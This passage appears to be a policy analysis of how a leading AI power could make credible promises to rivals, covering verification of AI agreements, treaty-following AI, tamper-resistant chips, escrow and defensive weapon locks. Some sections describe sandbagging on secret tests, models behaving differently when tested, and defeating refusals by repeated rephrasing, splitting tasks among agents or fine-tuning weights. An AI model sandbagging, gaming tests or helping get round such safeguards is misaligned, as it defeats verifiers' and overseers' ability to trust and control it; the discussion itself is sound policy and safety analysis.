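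Forethought would encourage China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. But China would have little voting power. Even if it bought all of the 23% on offer to later investors, the United States and the other founders would still hold 67%, just enough to outvote it on everything.

China could instead stay outside and stop training its most advanced models. In exchange, it would get restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of a 10% stake reserved for cooperative countries. The project would divide half of that stake equally among countries and half by population, so China would get a little under 1% of the equity. This is a poor return for giving up its own programme, since other governments would control the technology and decide whether to keep the promise.

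*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes far more equal terms. Its executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, and would take active decisions only by consensus, so each could veto the other. Equal vetoes suit this proposal because it would restrict AI development rather than create a shared laboratory. A deadlock over a proposed exception would leave the restrictions in place, whereas a deadlock in a joint laboratory would stop the work and tempt either side to continue alone.

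A member's departure would also be harder to manage in an AI laboratory than at CERN. Because CERN publishes its results, a departing member takes away little that others can't read. A member that left an AI project with a copy of the model weights could run the system itself. Forethought wants to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. That might stop the United States from taking the finished system, but American engineers would still know how to build another.

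ITER is the only existing project in the table that includes both the United States and China. Its seven members make components for a single reactor and share what they learn. It has survived unreliable behaviour by the United States, which left during planning, returned in 2003, and then cut nearly all its funding for 2008. The members can be this patient because fusion power is still far off and the reactor gives none of them a military advantage. Research is not due to start until 2034, almost three decades after they signed the agreement, and an AI project that slow would be irrelevant long before it finished.

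The International Space Station shows how mutual dependence can keep rivals cooperating. Russian spacecraft helped keep the station in orbit, American solar panels supplied much of its power, and from 2011 to 2020 American astronauts needed Russian capsules to reach it. The partnership survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China was never a partner, and since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with it. China has built its own station.

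To get the same effect, a Sino-American AI project would need each country to supply something the other could not soon replace. The United States could provide chips, and China could provide magnets and electrical equipment, since Chan reports that American data centres face a growing energy shortage while China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. That balance might not last, because a country with very advanced AI could probably replace a foreign supplier much faster than the nine years the United States needed to replace the Russian capsules.

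## Transparency about AI capabilities and what a rival could verify

A leader that shows its rival what its AI can do may calm the rival or frighten it, depending on what the rival believed before. In Patell and Guest's game, with the numbers used earlier, the rival waits as long as it thinks its chance of being dominated is below 20%. American openness that lowered Beijing's estimate from 30% to 10% would therefore prevent a war. But if Beijing had assumed that the American lead was small, learning how large it was could raise its estimate from 10% to 30% and start a war. Mazarr's reading of Chinese opinion suggests that Beijing is closer to the second case.

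Openness also creates a security risk. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is doing medical research also sees where the power lines enter and how the guards work, which could help a saboteur.

### Enough inspection to catch cheating, but not too much

Arming is wasteful, as war is, because two states could agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom make such agreements. A state can always let inspectors in to address the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation, so Coe and Vaynman look for the reason it refuses.

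In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly invest in arms, with some chance of success in each period. The other can tolerate this or respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. They can also make a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second offers it better terms. For the deal to last, the second state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first does better by complying, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

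A numerical example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose peace is worth 10 in total, while war now would be worth 6.5 to the inspecting state and 2 to the other. If the other state armed successfully, war would be worth 9 to it. Investing costs 0.1 per period, and both states value the next period at 90% of the present one.

In the first case, inspections reveal only cheating. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the deal can hold as long as the inspecting state has at least a 33% chance of catching it in each period. If the programme's chance of succeeding is 20%, the required chance of catching it rises to 82%.

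If inspections also reveal military secrets, war becomes more attractive to the inspecting state. The deal fails once war is worth more than about 7.4 to that state with the slower programme, or about 6.7 with the faster one. A technology that can deliver a large advantage quickly therefore needs more intrusive inspection, but the deal can withstand less intrusion before it fails.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would discover cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

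Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that hid weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

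Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count during construction. They didn't limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, but then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed inspecting only one production plant, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

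These cases fit the theory, but a government that wants to keep arming can also claim to need secrecy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) takes this harsher view, arguing that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider essential and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. Stalin's response to the Baruch Plan supports the first claim. He wanted a bomb whatever the inspection terms, so better instruments wouldn't have changed his mind, though they could help with a government that fears exposure.

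### Visible progress, or a dead zone for arms control

Sarah Kreps thinks too little visibility is the greater danger. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate before AGI arrives, while they are guessing about each other's progress. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AI development to move quickly and in plain view.

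Kreps wants developers to disclose test results, the computing power they used and some facts about their models, so that other governments can follow their progress. Her proposal stops short of inspections. She also hopes that AGI would help by forecasting how each side would interpret the other's moves.

This kind of disclosure is easy, and it would correct some bad guesses. But developers would choose what to disclose, and Kreps concedes that a state could gain by hiding its progress while its rival revealed its own. Her argument is also hard to reconcile with Fearon's model, in which a state may attack because it clearly sees the coming shift in power. In another chapter, Miles Brundage considers speed itself dangerous. He notes that companies now often give outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months.

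Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments could verify limits on AI even if they wanted to. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to look very closely to tell the uses apart, which would also reveal much about other military capabilities. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined an AI model's code and training data might learn about every weapon that relied on it.

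Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping AI-equipped weapons recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree to build military systems differently from civilian ones, using digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Members would audit each other's systems and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

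Vaynman and Volpe cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the launchers above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to cooperate because governments are valuable customers. American chemical firms had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

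Vaynman and Volpe say that this scheme depends on the first country to reach AGI not gaining a massive advantage over its adversaries, and on no country being able to keep an advantage secret for long. If those conditions held, a leader would have much less need to reassure its rivals. Watermarks also identify only the weapons whose makers attach them, so auditors would still have to find the rest.

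The dead-zone argument assumes that inspectors need to see a model's code and data. The INF sensor is a reason to doubt this, because it let inspectors check one fact about a missile without revealing anything else. Several research groups are now trying to do the same for computation.

### What a rival would need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the computing a state declares from the computing it hides. For declared work, a rival must confirm that the state trained and used its models as it said, and that the models have the properties it claims. The rival must also confirm that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work and that no hidden ones exist. A state that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest, so the scheme is only as reliable as that check.

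Counting chips is the main way to look for hidden projects, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and the supply chain is concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a strict draft treaty. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the authorities would track new chips from production onwards. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

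MIRI's draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training runs no larger than some already completed. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it doesn't help a leader that wants to reassure others while building it. MIRI's researchers accept that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement and that inspections could leak secrets. But any agreement that limited a leader's AI would need something like the chip count, because otherwise a rival could not rule out a second, secret programme.

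An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggests that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. That could spare the United States a difficult negotiation, but China would still face the American lead it fears.

In a known data centre, monitors could install devices that intercept the traffic between chips or measure the power the chips use. If a state declared work that should take up 70% of a centre's capacity but the meters indicated 95%, it would have to account for the other 25%. But these estimates have a margin of error, and a state could hide a small project within it.

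Monitors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save records during the run, and a trusted computer would rerun randomly chosen segments and compare the results with those records. If 5% of the segments were false, checking 60 at random would expose at least one about 95% of the time. If only one segment in a thousand were false, the same check would expose one about 6% of the time. A state might write code or choose data to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

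For the most sensitive models, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both countries would verify. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains how a neutral version could work:

1. While a state trains or runs a model at home, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints that identify data without revealing them.
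2. The state later brings the data to the neutral centre, where a computer checks them against the fingerprints.
3. The computer runs the rival's tests and releases only the results.

The tests would stay secret too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a state that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. Even if the tests stay secret, a model may deliberately do badly on them. Harack and colleagues count this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open challenges.

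Governments could use whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage first, because these don't require new technology. How much they would reveal depends on how many people a cheating state would need to involve and how loyal those people are.

### What exists so far

The demonstration that Harack described in April 2026 was much more modest than a treaty system. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to show that several parties could inspect code and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. Such experiments use technologies like confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden during processing.

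Harack thinks companies and regulators could already use this approach at scale. He wouldn't trust it with state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The participants also had good reasons to trust each other. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to the blogger tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Because Britain is a US ally, its access is little evidence of whether the same arrangement would work between Washington and Beijing.

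Much of the equipment for checking a rival was still at the research stage when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They expected that states could get around the chip features and external sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were fairly pessimistic and included rapid improvement in algorithms and developers who could split training among many small data centres.

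In April 2026 Harack still thought a robust system needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. A serious five-year effort that began at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031. That would be far too late under Brundage's 2025 forecast that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027, but early under Kreps's forecast that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

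These engineering estimates come largely from people proposing the methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which experts play a cheating state and try to evade the verification system. The results would be better evidence than a designer's confidence, particularly if the experts had the resources of a national intelligence agency.

### Which promises a rival could check

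Even if every method worked, a rival would learn from a test only what the leader's declared models could do at the time, not what the leader intended to do with them or what its next government would want. A model meant for defence could get the same result as one meant for attack.

Some promises leave more evidence than others.

| The leader promises | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
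|---|---|---|
| Not to train models above an agreed size | Chips, power use and training records | Better algorithms that achieve more with the same computing power |
| To share a particular model | That the answers come from that model | A better model that the leader keeps for itself |
| To make its AI respect other countries' sovereignty | The training data and behaviour of widely used models | A separate version for a small military unit |
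| To limit AI in weapons | Little, even after years of work on verification | Most of how the weapons behave |
| Not to attack or coerce | Nothing until it happens | The decision to do it |

Patell and Guest recommend a sovereignty promise, and Baker and colleagues think that states could verify similar norms in models that millions of people use. But most of their methods are for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, and using a finished model for a single cyberattack might take far fewer chips. They acknowledge that AI may not need to run on a large scale to be dangerous. The act a rival fears most could therefore be too small for these methods to detect.

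A promise to share the leader's best model is also harder to check than a promise to share a named one. The rival would have to know about every other model the leader had, and so would again have to search for hidden data centres.

Detection also has to come early enough for the rival to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections deter cheating because the other side can punish it. If the leader expelled the inspectors after gaining a decisive advantage, its rival would know immediately that the agreement was over but could do little about it. Expelling them a year earlier would give the rival a useful warning, though the rival might also see it as a reason to attack while it still could.

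A false alarm could have the same effect. If a faulty meter showed unexplained computing at an American data centre, Washington could explain the fault through the new incident channel, but Beijing would need access to the meter and the centre's records to confirm the explanation.

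## Technical devices that would make a promise enforce itself

Laws, treaties and shared laboratories all leave a determined leading state able to break its word. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that would remove that ability. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy knows it will fight. To reassure a rival, a leading state would instead have to make itself unable to advance.

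A complete guarantee would avoid both the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem, because no president could carry out the attack, regardless of how much the leader could gain from domination or who won the next election. But the guarantee would have to block every route to domination, and the rival would have to know that it did.

Most proposals start with the leader's AI systems. Developers could try to build them without dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons. These abilities may appear anyway as systems become generally more capable, so developers would have to find and remove them. Alternatively, a system could keep the abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another state's survival, even if its own government ordered it to.

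### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Developers train a model to follow a model specification, a document describing how they want it to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a requirement to respect other states' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already endorsed in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. They think this would have some value as a signal even if American officials could easily get around it. The government could strengthen the signal by requiring a public procedure for changing the specification and an audit whenever anyone removed the requirement.

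A more ambitious version builds on "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that such agents may matter most inside governments, because lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials only weakly, and prison and disgrace don't deter an AI agent. If AI replaced officers who might have refused an illegal order, a law-following design could restore some of the protection those officers gave.

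Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to agreements between states. Their agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, it could go through these steps:

1. The agent looks for ways in which the goal, or its plan for reaching it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible readings.
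3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the parties have set up.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is and compares this with the level of risk the parties have agreed to accept.
5. It either refuses or goes ahead.

Because the agent could read a very long treaty almost instantly, negotiators could write separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. Such detailed rules would suit a pledge that lists forbidden effects instead of trying to define coercion.

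AI systems are already fairly good at some of this legal work. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition in 2025. The arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis also tested models and found that they could correctly describe how lawyers identify customary international law, but did not use that method to reach their own answers.

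Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that governments may not need to see an agent's real reasoning. They could test it on many cases until both sides accepted its answers. This might work for ordinary disputes, but it would be less convincing for an order to disable China's nuclear forces, because testers could not stage that situation realistically. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

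A model trained to please its users may also interpret the law too loosely in their favour. An American model might, for example, classify an attack on China as the lawful defence of an ally. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance. That would expose some disagreements early, but each government would have to accept rulings that went against it.

### How refusals fail

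*Mind the Gap* (2026) treats the agent's decision loop as a technical weakness of the proposal and questions the assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse. Users already get models to do things their developers have forbidden. In this case, the person trying to defeat the safeguard might work for the government that owns the system, and could keep trying in private. If a model refused 99.9% of the time and each attempt were independent, an operator who rephrased an order 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

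The operator could also divide an attack among many agents. Each might see that the overall result was illegal but conclude that its own part was lawful, as Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge.

Someone with access to a model's weights can train away its refusals. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. A rival would therefore need to know that the model in use was the one it had inspected. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that nobody has changed the weights. They also suggest having agents connect regularly to a certified server that compares samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. Neither check would find an altered copy running in a hidden data centre.

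*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies a difficulty peculiar to treaties: governments amend them, whereas a rule against making biological weapons never needs to change. A model enforcing a treaty would have to accept real amendments and reject forged ones. An official might also try to deceive it with a false report that China had attacked first.

Even a model that never helped with an attack could do research that made one possible. An AI that refused to plan strikes on Chinese submarines might still help oceanographers build better sensors, which the navy could then use to find submarines. To prevent this, the AI would have to refuse a great deal of useful science, and the leader would lose much of what it wanted from AI.

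Successor systems create another route, because AI already helps to build the next generation of AI. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system would help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. The risk of failure would accumulate over generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

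If the rule did work, it could still be dangerous. Developers need to be able to change a system's goals when they discover a mistake, and this rule would be designed to make that harder. The same technique could make a bad rule permanent, whether the people who wrote it were careless or malicious. The two governments could keep a joint power to amend the rule, but then either could block a correction.

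Withdrawal from the treaty raises a similar difficulty, which Maas and Olasunkanmi leave unresolved. If American AI agents stopped following a treaty once the United States left it, rivals could count on the guarantee only for the length of the notice period. If the agents kept following it, the commitment would be much stronger, but few governments would accept AI agents that obeyed a treaty their own state had left.

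Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in 2025 that agents were still too "brittle, unreliable, and technically limited" for direct use in this role, though they expected suitable ones in the near to medium term. Scale AI already markets Defense Llama, a military model trained partly on the laws of war. But training a model on legal texts does not ensure that it will reliably obey them. The Hugging Face break-in showed that in 2026 developers still could not reliably keep agents within much simpler limits.

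### Chips that enforce rules

Rules built into chips would not depend on a model's willingness to refuse. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor.
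2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out.
3. It signs statements about the work that the AI chip has done. Processors on many chips combine these into a simple claim, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the details.
4. If its owners or governments choose, it also enforces rules. For example, it could block a large training run that lacked a licence.
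5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys used to sign statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip.
6. The processor has to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or it stops the AI chip from working.

The last two steps matter most for a promise about the future. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that visible evidence of tampering is enough to verify what chips have done, but guaranteeing what they will do requires an enclosure that disables a chip before an attacker can get around the rules. A leader with a decisive advantage might not care about leaving evidence.

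China would gain little from the device if Washington could change its rules alone, because Washington could then lift the restraint whenever it chose. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring several states to agree to any change, which could stop the United States from approving a huge training run without Chinese consent.

Such an arrangement would also need a rule for what happens when the two governments can't agree on a software update. If the chips stopped working until they agreed, either government could shut down the other's AI by withholding approval. If the chips kept running the old software, hackers would have more time to exploit known flaws. The second option seems less frightening, but the guarantee would weaken over time.

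The same devices could improve an offer of shared benefits. An American model could run on chips inside China, giving Chinese users private and irrevocable access without letting them copy or modify the model. The United States could not cut off this access as easily as it could rented access, and it would avoid the military risk of handing over the weights. But the access would not be irrevocable if the chips needed regular updates that only an American company could supply.

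To trust the system, a rival would have to check the published design and confirm that factories had followed it. It would also need to account for older chips without the device and new ones that a state might make in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat international trust in the devices as a requirement separate from the engineering.

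Chips can enforce a limit on computing more easily than a limit on a model's abilities. A chip could stop training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous skills, but developers could train the model to score badly. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list every worrying ability in advance. For chips inside weapons, they see no easy way to stop an army from swapping them for ordinary ones once a war began.

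Petrie and colleagues were confident in April 2025 that some version of the technology was feasible, though early ones might be less secure. Patell and Guest quote the group's estimate that it could take "several years" to develop, so even on schedule it would not be ready by the end of 2026. Some of the parts exist, including confidential computing. In April 2025, confidential computing on AI chips did not cover work spread across several chips, which large training runs need, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

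They also expected American export controls to encourage development. One rule they cited, the Biden administration's three-group system, would have required strict security in some foreign data centres from 2026, but its repeal removed that incentive.

### How China reacted to the idea of a controllable chip

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. A few days later, Nvidia's security chief wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

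The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. But part of the regulator's complaint was accurate, because the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Chinese officials could reasonably think that a feature added to catch smugglers might later be used for other purposes.

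Petrie and colleagues try to avoid this suspicion by making the design public and keeping the tamper response separate, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. These are good precautions, but someone could still use the compulsory updates to stop the chips. A public design also doesn't prove that a particular chip has no hidden circuit, which would be very hard to find among billions of transistors.

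Most of the devices enforcing an American promise of restraint would have to be in American data centres. The Pentagon would then have the same worry as the Chinese regulator, since a flaw known only to Beijing could disable American AI during a war. The Nvidia inquiry suggests that it would be difficult to persuade either government to accept such chips in its most important computers.

### Computing power as a hostage

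A leader could instead give another state control of something valuable, which the leader would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest call this escrow, after the arrangement in which a third party holds an asset until both sides have done what they agreed to do. It is a penalty rather than a true foreclosure guarantee, because the leader could still break its promise and accept the loss.

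Money makes a poor stake because someone has to decide when to return it. If the date is fixed, an aggressive leader can wait for its money and then attack. AI chips partly solve this problem because the leader could keep them indefinitely in a country it did not control and still use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host country would seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the holder could return the stake some years after the leader reached an agreed level of AI, which would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate.

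As with any penalty, the leader must expect to lose at least V, its gain from domination. If the leader would recover the stake by force with probability q, its expected loss is (1 − q) times the value of the stake, so the stake must be worth at least V/(1 − q).

Suppose domination is worth a tenth of America's annual output of about $30 trillion. If AI later makes the economy ten times larger, the gain from domination also grows tenfold.

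| Situation | Gain from domination | Chance of recovering the stake | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI growth | $3 trillion | None | $3 trillion |
| Before AI growth | $3 trillion | 50% | $6 trillion |
| After AI growth | $30 trillion | None | $30 trillion |
| After AI growth | $30 trillion | 50% | $60 trillion |

After the growth, a $3 trillion stake that was large enough at the start would cover only a tenth of the gain from breaking the promise, or a twentieth if the leader had an even chance of recovering the stake. Chips would also lose value because newer ones would replace them more cheaply. If the leader kept one million of its 2.5 million chips abroad and then built five million more at home, the share abroad would fall from 40% to about 13%.

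The agreement could require a fixed share of the leader's chips instead of a fixed number, but the rival would then need a reliable count of all of them. Patell and Guest also suggest a stake that grows with the economy, or one made up of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. The threat of losing artefacts seems very unlikely to stop a government that is prepared to dominate the world.

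The host would also have to be willing to act. If it destroyed the chips promptly, the leader would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But the host might think it safer to leave the chips intact than to provoke a state that had just shown its strength, and the leader might count on that. The rival would therefore have to judge whether the host would act, as well as confirm that the chips were there.

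This device needs little new technology, since companies already run data centres abroad and use them remotely. The obstacles are mostly political. Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to give up so much control over its own assets.

### Weapons that can act only in defence

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use for aggression. A shield might stay locked until its sensors detected an enemy attack. Patell and Guest point out that even an imperfect lock could help if it made a first strike likely to fail and a defence likely to succeed.

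A rival would have to inspect the weapons, make sure nobody could remove the locks, and check that the leader wasn't building unlocked replacements. Locked weapons would also need to make up most of the leader's arsenal. Otherwise, the shields could make the rival less safe, because the leader could strike first with unlocked weapons and use the shields to block retaliation. Soviet leaders feared Reagan's missile shield for the same reason.

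The locks also have to resist deception from both sides. The owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each government would have a reason to propose sensors or conditions that it secretly knew how to fool.

A simpler lock would depend only on the weapon's location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. This lock would be easier to build and inspect than one that has to determine who started a war. But a nuclear missile that could never enter Chinese airspace would be useless for retaliation against China. If the lock opened after a Chinese attack, it would again need a reliable way to detect such an attack.

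Existing locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. They stop unauthorised individuals but not the government that owns the weapon, because it holds the code. An active shield would have to restrain that government too, and no public evidence suggests that any country has deployed one.

### Automatic penalties after a first strike

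A government could also build in an automatic penalty, so that nobody would need the courage to impose it. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation and compare it to the snapback clause in the Iran deal.

A rival would have to check that the switch worked, that the leader couldn't bypass it, and that losing the assets would really hurt the leader. The leader could build new data centres outside the system, though this would take time and money. To cover those too, the penalty would have to trigger when anyone started building them, which would require even more intrusive monitoring.

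The leader would mainly fear a false alarm. An enemy might be able to blind an active shield just by jamming its sensors, but it would have to forge evidence of an attack to trigger a penalty. Forging an authenticated message is probably harder than jamming. Patell and Guest note, however, that creating a false reading on radar or seismic sensors may be easier than hiding everything from them.

If the leader would gain 10 from domination and the switch has an 80% chance of working, the penalty must be at least 12.5 to deter it. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, the leader should expect to lose about 2.3 over ten years even if it keeps its promise. Suppose it would lose 4 in a preventive war that the switch would rule out. A restrained leader should then accept the switch only if it thinks the chance of war without the switch is more than about 57%. A manual override would reduce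 the harm from false alarms, but an aggressive government could use it to escape the penalty.

The closest thing to such a switch today may be hackers' access to American infrastructure, which the leader never agreed to. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had entered critical infrastructure networks. Patell and Guest suggest that this kind of access may already give China a manual version of the switch. That access offers Beijing little lasting reassurance, because American engineers are trying to remove it.

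### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a pure form of self-enforcing promise in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what the first player gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that rational players can cooperate if each submits a computer program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program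 defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The promise is credible because it consists of the program itself, which nobody can change after the other side has read it. But it is very fragile, since two programs with the same purpose would defect against each other if one contained an extra space.

Caspar Oesterheld later found a more robust version. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation and each level copies the one below. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector averages 1.2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

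*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models in similar games. The models wrote programs that could read each other's code, and revised them over repeated rounds. Some of the programs cooperated, but others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive. Being able to read the code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to understand it and want to cooperate.

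This result is hard to apply to states because, unlike these programs, a government has no code that determines its future decisions. It can publish one doctrine and follow another, or replace its leaders after a rival has studied them. The program in Tennenholtz's game also acts as soon as the other side has read it, whereas a leading state might have years to change its mind.

Handing the decision to an AI system would not let rivals see how it would be made either. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that modern AI may be about as opaque as a human brain. Even with a map of all 302 neurons of a small worm, biologists still cannot fully explain its behaviour. And even if a system became transparent, it could already have changed something in the outside world that an inspector might miss. For a state, that could be an order to a secret weapons factory.

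One device in the essay is a jointly built arbitrator, far more capable than the systems it inspects, that could judge whether their promises were honest. It would be expensive and poorly suited to a large American lead in AI, because China would have to trust either an American system or one too weak to catch a clever deception.

The essay's more practical suggestion is to put the commitment in a device that is separate from the complicated mind behind it and simple enough for outsiders to see what it will do. A lock that stops a missile at a border comes close to this, unlike an AI model that follows a treaty. But Chinese engineers who checked the lock would learn about only one kind of missile, not about the cyberattack or new weapon that the leading state might use instead.
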